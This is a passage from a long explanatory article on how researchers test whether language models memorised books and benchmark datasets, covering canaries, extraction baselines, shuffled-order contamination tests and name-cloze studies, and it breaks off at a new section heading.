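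A score of 88.0% is no evidence of memory when a classifier can score 91.4% without using the model, although these results don't show that the models had forgotten their training texts. The classifier is a baseline like the no-text one, except that it uses the text instead of the model. For a test of order, the equivalent would be a program that was trained on neither group of novels and tries to order passages from both. If it does better on the older novels, some of the language model's advantage on them is probably not due to memory.

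Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training. The training texts are then chosen at random, as in *Hubble*, so they don't differ systematically from the held-out texts in date, style or fame.

### Why newer texts cannot fix the false-positive rate

Authors who want to prove in court that a company trained a model on their books need to know how often their test would give a positive result for a model that had not trained on those books. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that tests based on other texts can't supply this number.

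Their first reason is that the false-positive rate concerns one text and many possible models, whereas a test on newer books uses many texts and one model. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain novel would still, by chance in training, predict its wording unusually well, but that no model would do so for any newer novel. The test on newer novels would then suggest a false-positive rate of zero, although the true rate for that novel is 50%. The true rate could be measured only by retraining the model many times without the novel.

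The second reason is that publishing a book affects what people write elsewhere. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could just as well have picked "Leo Osborne". A model trained only on Wikipedia would still find the published version of the first book more likely than a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the model was trained on the book, when it only had secondhand knowledge of it. Zhang, Das and colleagues think some authors have made a similar mistake by citing ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence that it was trained on them.

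### Inserting a random text before training

An author or publisher can avoid both problems by adding a short, randomly chosen string, called a canary, to a text before anyone collects it for training. Suppose a publisher picks one string at random from a list of 1,000 and hides it in the code of a web page. Later, the publisher ranks all 1,000 strings by how well the model predicts them. If the model never saw the chosen string, nothing distinguishes it from the other 999, so its chance of ranking in the top ten is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. With a list of N strings, the chance of ranking in the top k is at most k/N.

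This holds for any model, because the publisher's random choice did not depend on the model. But the string must be meaningless and hard to notice, or readers may quote it and the model could learn it from the quotations. Publishers can also watermark the text itself by using words from a secret random list slightly more often than usual. Zhang, Das and colleagues report that this watermark can be detectable even if only 5% of the training text has it.

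Both methods show whether a model was trained on a source, not how much of the story it remembers, and both must be set up before training. Nobody can insert a canary into the copies of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* that developers have already collected.

### Long recitations and matched controls

For books already in circulation, Zhang, Das and colleagues accept one other kind of evidence, which is the model reciting a long passage that the prompt does not give away. A long passage has so many plausible alternatives that a model is very unlikely to produce the exact wording by chance. If researchers try P prompts and U outputs are roughly equally plausible, the false-positive rate is at most about P/U. They can't count U, but it grows very quickly with the length of the passage.

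Researchers usually count a match as memorised only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a paper that used a minimum of five words and reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. In that study, the researchers gave the models detailed summaries of short excerpts and had them write each excerpt 100 times. A book with 300 excerpts would produce 30,000 outputs, about 100 times the length of the book. Any five-word run that also appeared somewhere in the book counted as memorised, unless it was in the prompt. Cooper points out that the paper does not report what percentage this method would give for a book the models had never seen. The researchers also found exact matches hundreds of words long, which Cooper accepts as genuine.

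Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often short matches wrongly suggest memorization. They gave a model with 32 billion weights the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data. For comparable passages outside the training data, it did so about 24% as often. Roughly a quarter of the matches on training passages were therefore the kind of text the model could predict without having seen the passage.

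They propose a test that uses such comparable passages as controls. If there are N controls and r of them score at least as high as the passage in question, then

p = (1 + r) / (N + 1).

If only nine of 999 controls match or beat a passage, its p-value is 10 / 1,000, or 1%. The p-value is valid if an unseen passage would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. That condition fails if the controls differ from the passage in date or style, and Cooper and colleagues say researchers can only do their best to match them. For books, they pair works by the same author from before and after the training cutoff, such as Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* and *The Secret of Secrets*.

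Newer books have so far worked well as controls for long recitations. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested Llama models on four books published in 2025. For one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only the copyright notice. The notice matters because a new book can contain old text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) likewise warns that its own control, a 2025 book, may quote earlier sources.

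An imperfectly matched control matters less when the difference in probability is very large. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books and found that an unseen 50-token passage rarely had a probability above a threshold, which ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ depending on the book. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens averages about 0.38 per token. If the model gives a 50-token passage from an older novel a probability of 0.5, the average is about 0.99. A difference in style between two novels by the same author could hardly explain such a large gap.

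Differences on a test of passage order are much smaller. A gap of five or ten percentage points between older and newer novels could easily come from style or secondhand knowledge. Reciting a page also doesn't show that a model knows where the page belongs in the book. If the model could start from one passage and recite the novel all the way to the other, that would be better evidence that it knows their order.

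## Can the order be made impossible to guess?

Researchers can shuffle a text's passages at random, put the shuffled text in the prompt and ask about the new order, which can't be guessed from general knowledge. If a novel describes a wedding in one passage and the husband's funeral in another, a random shuffle is equally likely to put either one first, so someone who always guesses that the wedding comes first will be right only about half the time.

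Chance level, which is the wrong baseline for an ordinary novel, is the right one for a shuffled novel, and nobody has to measure it. The correction formula becomes

m = (a − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 2a − 1,

so if a model puts 70% of the pairs in the right order, the estimate is that it remembers the order of 40% of them.

Shuffling works for testing in-context memory, but researchers can't shuffle a novel that a model has already been trained on. To test parametric memory, they can use texts whose order may have been arbitrary from the start, such as lists of exam questions.

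### *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* in random order

Pink and colleagues (2026) cut Christie's novel into blocks of four sentences and put the blocks in random order. They made four shuffled versions this way and drew 600 new pairs of 50-word passages from each. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B the whole shuffled text and asked which passage in each pair came first. They asked every question twice, with the labels A and B swapped, and averaged the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so a bias toward answering A could not affect the score.

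Accuracy rose with the distance between the passages, as it had on the intact novel. To estimate how large a difference between the two texts chance alone would produce, the researchers randomly reassigned the labels "intact" and "shuffled" 20,000 times within each range of distances. Neither model did significantly better on the intact novel at any distance. The smallest p-values after correction for multiple comparisons were 0.307 for the 8B model and 0.104 for the 70B model.

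The models did better on passages that were farther apart even in the shuffled versions, where distance offers none of the clues that make the order easier to guess in an ordinary novel. They must have retained rough information about each passage's position in the prompt, enough to order distant passages but not close ones.

Each block keeps its four sentences in order, so some local clues remain. But if sentences average 12 words, a block has about 48, and two 50-word passages can share a block only if they are almost adjacent. Both models were near chance on close pairs in the intact novel, so these clues probably made little difference.

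The shuffled versions also help check for contamination. The models may have trained on the novel, but memory of the original order would not help with a shuffled version, and accuracy was about the same on both. Pink and colleagues conclude that contamination did not substantially affect their results. The prompt could even have misled the models, because it still called the shuffled text the complete book and asked which passage was first in *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. A model that answered from memory of the real novel would have scored about 50%.

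People who retold scrambled stories drifted back towards the original order, and GPT-4o often gave the usual order of events for shuffled videos. The Llama models had an easier task because they only had to compare the positions of two passages quoted word for word in the question, rather than produce a whole sequence that made sense.

### How the models kept track of position

The same study found a position signal in one attention head of each model, and this signal explains how a model can order passages when there is no plot.

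To find this signal, Pink and colleagues divided their list of 60,000 random nouns into 1,200 passages of 50 words. Each head stores a list of numbers for every token it processes. The researchers averaged these lists over each passage, then found the first principal component, the single direction along which the averages varied most. Because random nouns don't form a story, a direction that sorts the passages correctly must reflect their position.

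They tested the directions they had already found on five other documents, the four shuffled novels and a House of Commons transcript from September 2025. They looked for heads in which the same direction tracked position both when the model first read a passage and when it read the passage again in the question. One head in each model scored far above the rest. When the 8B model read a passage in the question, an average of 64% of this head's attention went to the place where the passage had first appeared. In the 70B model, the figure was 39%.

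The researchers removed the signal, which cut accuracy by 10% to 15%, with a simple subtraction. If x is the head's output and w is the position direction (with length 1), the new output is

x − (x · w)w.

This deletes the part of x along w and leaves the rest alone. The change applied only while the model was reading the two passages in the question, so the model had read the novel normally.

In the 8B model, they repeated the removal for every attention head, using each head's own direction, and found no other head that the model needed for high accuracy. It is therefore unlikely that just any small disturbance would have caused the same loss. In the 70B model, they tried 180 heads, and removing the direction from some of the others improved accuracy.

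Llama's design already includes rotary positional encoding, a method that represents how far apart two tokens are. The position signal does not simply copy this information, since it became stronger when the researchers switched the method off in the 8B model. An untrained version of the model with random weights had hardly any signal, so the model probably acquired it during training. The researchers did not test accuracy with the method switched off, because the change disrupts the model's answers in general.

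Smaller experiments on two other models gave similar but weaker results. Removing the equivalent head lowered Mistral 7B v0.2's accuracy from 60% to 50% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 65% to 60%. Qwen must have had another way to order the passages, which could be a different position signal or clues in the story.

### What the shuffled novel leaves open

The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the models did equally well on both texts. The study had only 296 pairs from the intact novel, against 2,400 from the shuffled versions, and compared them separately in each distance range. Suppose one range had 50 intact pairs and 400 shuffled ones, with accuracy around 65%. Chance alone could then produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points. Even with all distances combined, it could produce a difference of about 6 points. Clues in the story could therefore have added 5 points to the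 scores on the intact novel without producing a significant difference.

A stronger test would use more pairs from the intact novel and set in advance the largest difference that would not matter, such as 3 points. If the whole margin of error around the measured difference fell within that limit in either direction, the researchers could call the two scores practically equal.

Success on the shuffled text also does not rule out that the models use the story when there is one. The removal experiment is better evidence on this point because it used the intact novel, where the models could have relied on the plot but apparently did not.

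Researchers could get more direct evidence from the shuffled versions by separating the pairs whose shuffled order matches the original, about half of them, from those whose order is reversed. A model that uses only position should do equally well on both groups, while one that favors the order that makes sense, or remembers the real novel, should do better on the matching pairs. If a model scored 75% on the intact novel, 75% on matching pairs and 65% on reversed ones, its overall score on the shuffled versions would be 70%, and comparing that with the intact score could miss the difference. The split would show a gap of 10 points, and with 1,200 pairs in each group the margin of error would be about 4 points. Researchers would have to leave out passages that straddle two blocks, since these have no single place in the original. Pink and colleagues compared accuracy by distance, not by whether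 the two orders agreed.

Pink and colleagues' conclusion also applies to only one way of asking the question. The models did not reason in writing before answering, and the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two options. The researchers say that models may use the story in other tasks or with other prompts.

### Lists whose order was arbitrary from the start

To test what a model learned in training, *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses datasets whose items could have come in any order, such as a file of 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A knowledgeable model may answer all of them correctly without having seen the file. But it has no basis for predicting that question 2 follows question 1 unless it saw them in that order in training.

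Statisticians call such a list exchangeable. Formally, if the items are x₁ to xₙ, every order π of the same items is equally likely:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x_π(1), x_π(2), …, x_π(n)).

The researchers join all the items into one long text and compute the probability that the model gives it. They do the same for random shuffles of the items. The logarithm of the probability is a sum over the items, each predicted from those before it:

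log P(x₁, …, xₙ) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Every shuffle contains the same items, so a model that can easily predict those items gives every order a high probability. General knowledge doesn't help the model predict which order was published. If the model still gives the published order a clearly higher probability than the others, its training data must have included that order or a text derived from it.

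To measure how much it stands out, the researchers treat the shuffles as controls and use the same formula as Cooper and colleagues do for passages from newer books. With m shuffles, of which k score higher than the published order,

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

If the published order ranks above all 99 shuffles, p = 0.01. For a model that was never trained on the list, each of the 100 orders would be equally likely to rank first, so this result would occur only 1% of the time.

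Unlike newer books, the shuffles are perfectly matched controls, provided that the list really is exchangeable.

### Dividing the list into shards

This simple version has two weaknesses. First, with m shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence requires a huge number of shuffles, and the model has to process the entire list for each one. Second, the published order has to score better than nearly all the shuffles, but a few may score well for reasons unrelated to training, such as placing two near-identical items side by side.

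Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version. They divide the list into consecutive groups, called shards, and shuffle the items within each one. For shard i they calculate

sᵢ = (log probability of the published order) − (average log probability of the shuffled orders).

If the model has never met the list, these differences should average zero. A t-test then checks whether their average is reliably above zero, given how much they vary. Suppose there are 50 shards, the average difference is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then

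t = 0.5 / (1.5 / √50) ≈ 2.4,

which gives a p-value of about 0.011. If the average difference were 1.5, the p-value would be about 3 in a billion. The published order only has to do somewhat better than average in most shards, and 50 shuffles of each can be enough to reach such a low value.

In the researchers' trials, detection worked best with 10 to 20 shards. With fewer, the t-test had too few values, and with many more, each shard contained too few items. Increasing the number of shuffles per shard beyond about 25 helped little.

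### How many copies does the test need?

To find out, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They added ten test sets to the training data, most with about 1,000 items, and included each set between 1 and 100 times. They had shuffled the items in each set beforehand, so they knew the order was arbitrary.

| Copies in training | Test sets | p-value from shuffling the whole list | p-value from the sharded test |
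|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 to 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | 0.01 | Too small to distinguish from zero |

The 0.01 in the third column is the lowest value possible with the 100 shuffles used. In a further experiment with one, two, four and seven copies, the sharded test began to detect some sets at two. Oren and colleagues put the threshold for reliable detection at around four.

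A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen a dataset. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the sharded test as one of three checks to find models that had not trained on certain exams. Ten of the 14 candidates passed all three. The sharded test alone could have missed a model that had seen an exam only once, or with its questions in a different order.

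Five passes through nine novels did not improve the book-trained models' accuracy at ordering passages, whereas Oren and colleagues could detect the order of a list after about four copies. One likely reason is that the list test puts the preceding items in the prompt, so the model only has to assign the next one a slightly higher probability than it otherwise would. The Sequence Order Recall Task gives no such lead-in.

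### When the order is not arbitrary

A novel violates the assumption because any competent model will assign a higher probability to the true order of its sentences than to a random one, whether or not the model was trained on the book. The test might work for a book of unrelated riddles, unless the editor put the easy ones first.

Many exam files fail it too. They may number their items or repeat the same material in neighbouring questions. To check for this, Oren and colleagues ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, which could not have seen the exams. On MMLU, a collection of exams in 57 subjects, BioMedLM gave p-values of practically zero for high-school European history and world history, probably because consecutive history questions often quote the same source. An extract from a speech is much easier for a model to predict if it also appeared in the previous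 question.

Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 files were not in arbitrary order. They left out 14 that the test had flagged for BioMedLM or for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and combined the results for the other 43. The p-values were 0.014 for Llama 2 7B and 0.011 for Mistral 7B. They treat these as a hint of mild contamination rather than proof, because they chose the files by a rule of thumb and the results for different files may be related.

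Across seven other datasets, only one result stood out, a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. Among the 31 results for the four models under suspicion, chance would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time. The researchers call the result borderline. They ask dataset publishers to shuffle the items before release and say so, which would guarantee that the assumption holds.

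### Later uses of the test

Later work shows why the test needs a control model. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, applied the test to seven models and seven multilingual datasets. They counted any p-value below 0.0013 as contamination and found it in 45 of the 49 combinations. But they report no results for a model that could not have seen the data. Among the datasets, XQuAD has several questions about each paragraph, and XNLI pairs each sentence with several others in turn. Even a model that had never seen these files might assign a higher probability to their published order. The 45 positive results therefore cannot show how much of the data the models saw in training.

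Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, included control models when they tested models that answer questions about medical images. They compared the published order of each dataset with 10,000 shuffles. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, the p-value was 0.0020 for LLaVA-OneVision, but it was 0.0016 for BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model with no known medical training of this kind. Xu and colleagues withdrew their initial finding of contamination and attributed the result to the dataset's order, which seems to group questions by source slide.

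On another dataset, OmniMedVQA, five models had p-values of 0.0028 or less, while BLIP-2 had 1.000. Xu and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of contamination, but there are two reasons to doubt it. First, they scored each question separately and then shuffled the saved scores, without running the models on the questions in a new order. This can reveal a pattern in where the easy questions fall, but not whether one question makes the next more predictable to a model. Second, BLIP-2's p-value of 1.000 means that almost every shuffle scored higher than the published order, which would be as rare as a p-value near zero if the order were arbitrary. The order of OmniMedVQA therefore probably has some structure, and the five low p-values may reflect it.

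### The order of answer options, and of training itself

The same idea works within a single multiple-choice question. Four options can appear in 24 orders. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) flags a question as seen if a model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to any of the other 23. If the order is arbitrary, an unseen question has a 1 in 24 chance (about 4%) of being flagged by mistake.

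They further trained Llama 2 7B on 500 MMLU questions and tested it on those and 500 others. After one pass, the method flagged 62% of the training questions. Their figures imply that it also flagged about 20% of the others, nearly five times the expected 4%. Question writers have habits, such as listing numbers from smallest to largest or putting "all of the above" last, and a model can learn these from other exams. Some of the questions may also have been in Llama 2's original training data. In a similar experiment with Qwen2 7B and a Chinese collection of exams, the method flagged about 6% of the other questions after one pass, close to the expected rate.

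Ni and colleagues then ranked 35 models by the share of questions flagged, and the Qwen family had the highest shares. Because the false-positive rate can vary from 6% to 20%, those shares are not reliable estimates of how many questions a model has seen.

Model developers who shuffle their training texts know that the order is random. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* uses this order to test whether another model derives from the developer's. A derived model should tend to favour texts that came late in the original training run, but a model with a separate origin should not, whatever it has learned about the texts. The researchers tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from two openly documented families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the p-value was about 1 in 100 million or lower. The test requires a record of the training order, which for most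 commercial models only the developer has.

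## Can questions be chosen that only a reader could answer?

Researchers can choose what to ask about a novel, even if a model has already trained on it and they can't shuffle its text. If they keep only the questions that non-readers get wrong, general knowledge contributes almost nothing, and the score is close to a direct measure of memory. With a no-text baseline of g = 0.01 and a score of a = 0.40, the correction formula gives m = 0.39 / 0.99, or about 0.39. The main difficulty is showing that non-readers get these questions wrong.

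### Filling in a missing name

In a cloze test, people fill in a word removed from a text. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, removed characters' names from novels. In one example, someone "dressed and hatted" comes through a door with a cup of tea, and the missing name is Gerty. A guesser who knows English can tell that a person belongs in the gap, but not which person.

The study used 571 works of English-language fiction published between 1749 and 2020. A program searched each book for passages of whole sentences, 40 to 60 tokens long, that contained one person's name and no other name of any kind. Otherwise, a mention of Watson or Baker Street would give away Sherlock Holmes. The study took 100 such passages at random from each book and left out books with fewer. The prompt stated that the model had seen the passage in training and had to guess even if unsure.

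Chang and colleagues used three baselines to find out how well a non-reader would do. In the first, one of the researchers guessed the names from the passages alone. The second always answered "Mary", the most frequent name in the set, and the third was BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

| Who answered | Books | Correct names |
|---|---|---|
| One of the researchers | Passages from the same set | 0% |
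| Always "Mary" | All | 0.6% |
| BERT | Almost every book | Near 0% |
| GPT-4 | *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% |
| GPT-4 | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% |
| GPT-4 | Novels from before 1923 | 24.4% |
| GPT-4 | Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| GPT-4 | Pulitzer prize nominees | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

Guessing could not plausibly explain a score of 98%, but the low scores are harder to interpret. In seven of the nine categories of mostly modern fiction, GPT-4 scored between 1.7% and 3.3%, and the baselines are too limited to show whether those scores reflect memory.

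One person's failure to guess the names is weak evidence that they can't be guessed. If the researcher tried 100 passages and got none right, their true success rate could still be about 3%, and someone else might guess better. Always answering "Mary" ignores the passage, whereas a good guesser would choose different names for a Nigerian farmer and a Victorian governess. BERT was given only the passage and wasn't told to supply a name, so it could fill the gap with any word.

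A baseline can go wrong if the model was trained on the book being tested. BERT, for example, got 13% of the names in *Fifty Shades of Grey* right, and Chang and colleagues found that novel in one of the collections on which BERT had trained.

### Where the wrong guesses came from

Chang and colleagues also looked at the models' wrong guesses. They took the tenth of the books on which GPT-4 had scored highest and the tenth on which it had scored lowest, and picked an equal number of typical character names from each. On the remaining books, the models wrongly guessed names from the high-scoring group more often than names from the low-scoring group, with log-odds of 1.34 for ChatGPT and 1.37 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio is nearly four to one for both models.

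The researchers conclude that information from memorised books affects the models' answers about other books. Some of the models' preference for names from the memorised books could also arise because the heroes of English classics often have common names.

A model that often answers "Alice" will get some passages about Alice right without recalling them, so the habit can raise its score on a famous book. To measure the habit, researchers could give the same model passages from novels it can't have seen and count how often it answers "Alice".

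A model can also get a name right by recognising the book. If the main character's name is the answer to 70 of a novel's 100 passages, a model that identifies the novel and always names the main character will score 70%. This requires knowledge of the novel but not memory of the passages, and that knowledge may have come from excerpts quoted online.

### Names that give themselves away

The name cloze works less well when the passages contain more clues. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) masked one name in passages of about 500 characters, which could also contain other names. GPT-4o filled in 61% of the names in scientific papers from 2020, which were probably in its training data. It still filled in 50% in papers from after its training cutoff.

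On Wikipedia, GPT-4o correctly identified 80% of the names in both older and newer passages. That comparison is less useful because the newer passages came from later versions of the same articles, so GPT-4o may already have seen much of the text.

Removing the other names helped, but not enough. When Janicki and colleagues masked every name in the scientific passages, GPT-4o still recovered an average of 32% of them in the newer papers. A paper's subject often suggests the names in it. For example, a passage about bell curves may well mention Gauss, whereas a mention of a cup of tea gives no clue that the missing name is Gerty.

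Other words can be as hard to guess as names. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) uses a reference model to find words that are hard to predict from their context, such as "loam" for the ground on which a woman rests her head. Asking a model to fill in these words identified memorised passages more precisely than asking it to continue the text. The method should work best with a reference model that hasn't memorised the book. Otherwise the reference model will predict the book's unusual words easily, and the researchers will discard some of their best questions.

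### The same passages in ten languages

*OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) used the name cloze to test whether models can recall a book in a language in which they have probably never seen it. The researchers took 1,594 passages from 20 novels, each naming only one character, and matched the English text with published translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. They searched for published translations in six other languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, found none, and made machine translations instead.

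They relaxed some of the 2023 rules by allowing longer passages and letting a name appear more than once in a passage. But they chose passages so that a few names would not dominate, because the 2023 set had too many common answers, such as "Alice", which made it easier.

As a control, they ran the same tests on nine books published in 2024. They also asked the models to name the title and author of each passage with the character's name left in.

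| Passages | Model | Title and author correct | Missing name correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | GPT-4o | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Published translations | GPT-4o | 83.4% | 19.7% |
| New translations | GPT-4o | 69.4% | 6.3% |
| Books from 2024 | All models together | 0.1% | 1.5% |

This baseline is better than one person's guesses because it comes from language models guessing on whole books they had probably not seen. Correcting for it hardly changes the result for the English originals, where the formula gives a remembered share of about 38%. For the new translations, the estimate is about 5% and depends heavily on the baseline. GPT-4o may guess better than the average model in the study, and if its own baseline were 4%, the estimate would fall to 2.4%.

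Given the 1.5%, GPT-4's low scores in the 2023 study, such as 1.7% or 2.6%, could be mostly guesswork. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the passages and models differ.

The results for the new translations suggest that some of the models' knowledge doesn't depend on the wording of a particular edition. If no Tahitian version of *Dracula* existed before the researchers made one, a model that fills in a missing name in it must be using what it learned in other languages.

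### What it means to succeed on shuffled words

Srivastava and colleagues also put the words of each passage in random order. Accuracy on the name cloze fell by 11.7 percentage points in English and by 1.1 in the new translations, where it was already low. Models still recovered some names from shuffled passages of the English originals and the published translations, but their accuracy on shuffled passages from the 2024 books was 0.9%.

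A passage whose words have been shuffled has no sentences to remember, so a model that still supplies the right name must be using the vocabulary. The words "rabbit", "waistcoat" and "pocket" in any order may be enough to suggest *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and therefore Alice. The models almost never succeeded on books they hadn't seen, so this is knowledge of the book. But it is a loose association between a set of words and a character, which a model could also learn from a detailed summary.

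The 11.7 points don't isolate memory for exact wording either, because shuffling also hides who is speaking and what the missing person is doing. Those clues help a model choose between two characters from the same book.

A model that can name a character from a passage whose words have been shuffled has not shown that it knows where in the novel the passage belongs. A high score on the name cloze is therefore no evidence that the model would do well on Book-SORT, which tests order.

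### Changing the names so that memory cannot help

Researchers can also keep questions that a person can answer from the passage, but change the passage so that memory of the original is less useful. If a model's accuracy then falls, it was probably relying on that memory.

In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) replaced the main characters' names in six tests based on television scripts, films and novels. The new names came from another culture, so Monica in the sitcom *Friends* became Bojing. In one test, the model has to work out who is speaking in a piece of dialogue without the speakers' names. GPT-4o's accuracy on it fell from 78.2% to 32.0%. On the other five tests, which use different measures, its scores fell by 4.0 to 17.2 points.

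Jiang and Ferraro attribute the drop mainly to the loss of verbatim memory, but it could also reflect the loss of other knowledge about the characters. A model may know from reviews and fan sites that Monica is tidy and bossy, and it can't use that knowledge when she is renamed Bojing. The researchers gave the model short descriptions of the renamed characters to make up for this, but the descriptions made little difference. The new names listed for *Friends* also swap the characters' genders, although the main text describes the replacements as keeping gender the same. The swap could confuse a model for reasons unrelated to memory.

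Three people answered 100 multiple-choice items, first with the original names and then with the new ones, to check that the new names hadn't spoiled the questions. One person's accuracy rose by 0.9 points, and the others' fell by 2.7 and 7.2. These figures come from the appendix, but the main text gives the largest change as only 2.2 points. The person whose accuracy fell by 7.2 points was the only one who knew the series. That drop would be expected if the new names block memory, but one person's answers to 100 questions can't establish that they do.

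The same three people then saw each renamed passage with its official answer and judged whether the renaming had changed the answer or made it ambiguous. They reported no problems in any of their 300 judgements. This suggests that the official answers remained correct, though with 100 items checked, up to about 3% of all the questions could still be faulty.

The accuracy check is weaker because everyone saw the original version first. People could repeat an answer they remembered, even if the renamed passage no longer contained enough clues. Giving each version to different people would avoid this.

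Changing the names also doesn't stop a model from recognising a story. When Srivastava and colleagues masked the character's name in the English passages, the models still named the title and author from the remaining words in 33.6% of passages on average, down from 63.8%. The renamed *Hamlet* that Fan and colleagues used has the same weakness, since a prince who meets his father's ghost is easy to recognise under any name.

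Renaming characters would probably do even less to stop a model from using its memory to answer questions about the order of events. If Poirot were renamed throughout *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, the order would stay the same, and a model that recognised the plot could still use its memory of that order.

### Training a model on text without names

Researchers can try to keep knowledge about named people and places out of the model instead of changing the test. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained small models in pairs, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text after a program had replaced names with labels such as PERSON184. Each label stayed the same throughout a document, so the model could still track who did what.

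They then fine-tuned the models on practice questions for each test. The table gives average scores for a model with 1.7 billion weights.

| Change to the training text | Factual questions without a passage | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 55.6% |
| Random words masked | 28.7% | 56.2% |
| Half of the detected names replaced | 20.9% | 55.9% |
| Three quarters of the detected names replaced | 9.0% | 58.4% |
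| All of the detected names replaced | 2.9% | 60.8% |

Recall of facts almost disappeared, while commonsense scores rose slightly. Masking random words at a similar rate reduced recall much less, so the drop came specifically from losing the names. The researchers normally replaced the names in the test questions too, which would make some of them impossible to answer. But they report the same 2.9% recall when they left those names in, so the questions alone don't explain the drop.

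A model like this could be a useful non-reader for choosing questions, because it has common sense but knows little about particular people and places. It still knows something about them, because the program missed 10% to 13% of the names, and dates and numbers stayed in the text. A description such as "the 44th President" can also identify someone without a name.

Names have to be removed from the training text from the start. When Cohen and colleagues took an ordinary model and trained it further on text without names, it still answered 28.5% of the factual questions. Researchers therefore can't use this method to turn an existing commercial model into a non-reader. The largest model in the study had 3 billion weights, and a stronger one might guess answers that these models could not.

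The method also would not remove memory of a plot, because a novel without names still presents its events in the same order. A model could learn from it that PERSON12's wedding comes before PERSON7's funeral. For a test of order, researchers would have to leave the novel out of the training data.

### What the chosen questions leave out

A question that only a reader could answer may be too hard for most readers. Someone who loved the novel with Gerty in it may not remember who brought the tea. Chang and colleagues tested a person who was guessing but report no results for people who had read the books, so it's hard to say whether a score of 30% on a novel is worse or far better than a human reader's.

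A model can also identify a book and still fail the name cloze. On the same English passages with the name masked, Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct title and author 43.8% of the time but the missing name only 23.3% of the time, so in at least a fifth of the passages it identified the book but not the character.

High name cloze scores are associated with some other kinds of knowledge. Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to estimate a book's year of first publication from a 250-word passage. Its average error was 0.6 years for the 10% of books with the highest name cloze scores and 14.5 years for the 10% with the lowest. They also asked it how much time passes within a passage, which depends more on events. Its estimates had a correlation with human estimates of 0.47 for the top fifth of books by name cloze score and 0.46 for the bottom fifth. Knowing the names in a book apparently did little to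 help GPT-4 judge how much time passes in a scene.

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, ran the name cloze on 12,916 books and found higher accuracy for those in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers could have used for training. The effect was larger for less popular books. Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that filling in names is a very narrow definition of a model's "performance". A higher score is still evidence that a model has been exposed to a book's text, but it supports only limited conclusions about the model's other abilities.

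Choosing questions about order is even harder, because blind guessing gets half of them right. Researchers should look for pairs of passages on which non-readers split about evenly, rather than pairs that most non-readers get wrong. A pair that misleads most people probably comes from a flashback or some other surprise in how the story is told. If a test contained only such pairs, the non-reader baseline would be well below 50%, so a model that ignored commonsense and guessed at random would beat it and appear to remember the text.

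Finding evenly split pairs takes many non-readers. Suppose ten non-readers judge each pair, and the researchers keep it if three to seven of them are right. They will keep about 89% of the pairs that non-readers can guess only at chance, but also about 62% of the pairs that non-readers guess correctly 70% of the time. A second group of non-readers should judge the remaining pairs to provide a fresh baseline.

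Even a perfect selection of questions would leave out much of what readers remember. People are most likely to recall events such as weddings, deaths and arrests, and the order of these events is often the easiest to guess. A reader might remember the whole plot of a novel but none of its minor scenes. If researchers remove every pair of events whose order can be guessed, this reader may score close to chance (50%) on the rest and appear to remember nothing. Researchers who want to measure memory of plot need to keep the guessable pairs and report them separately, with their own no-text baseline.

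## What does a high or a low score without the text show?

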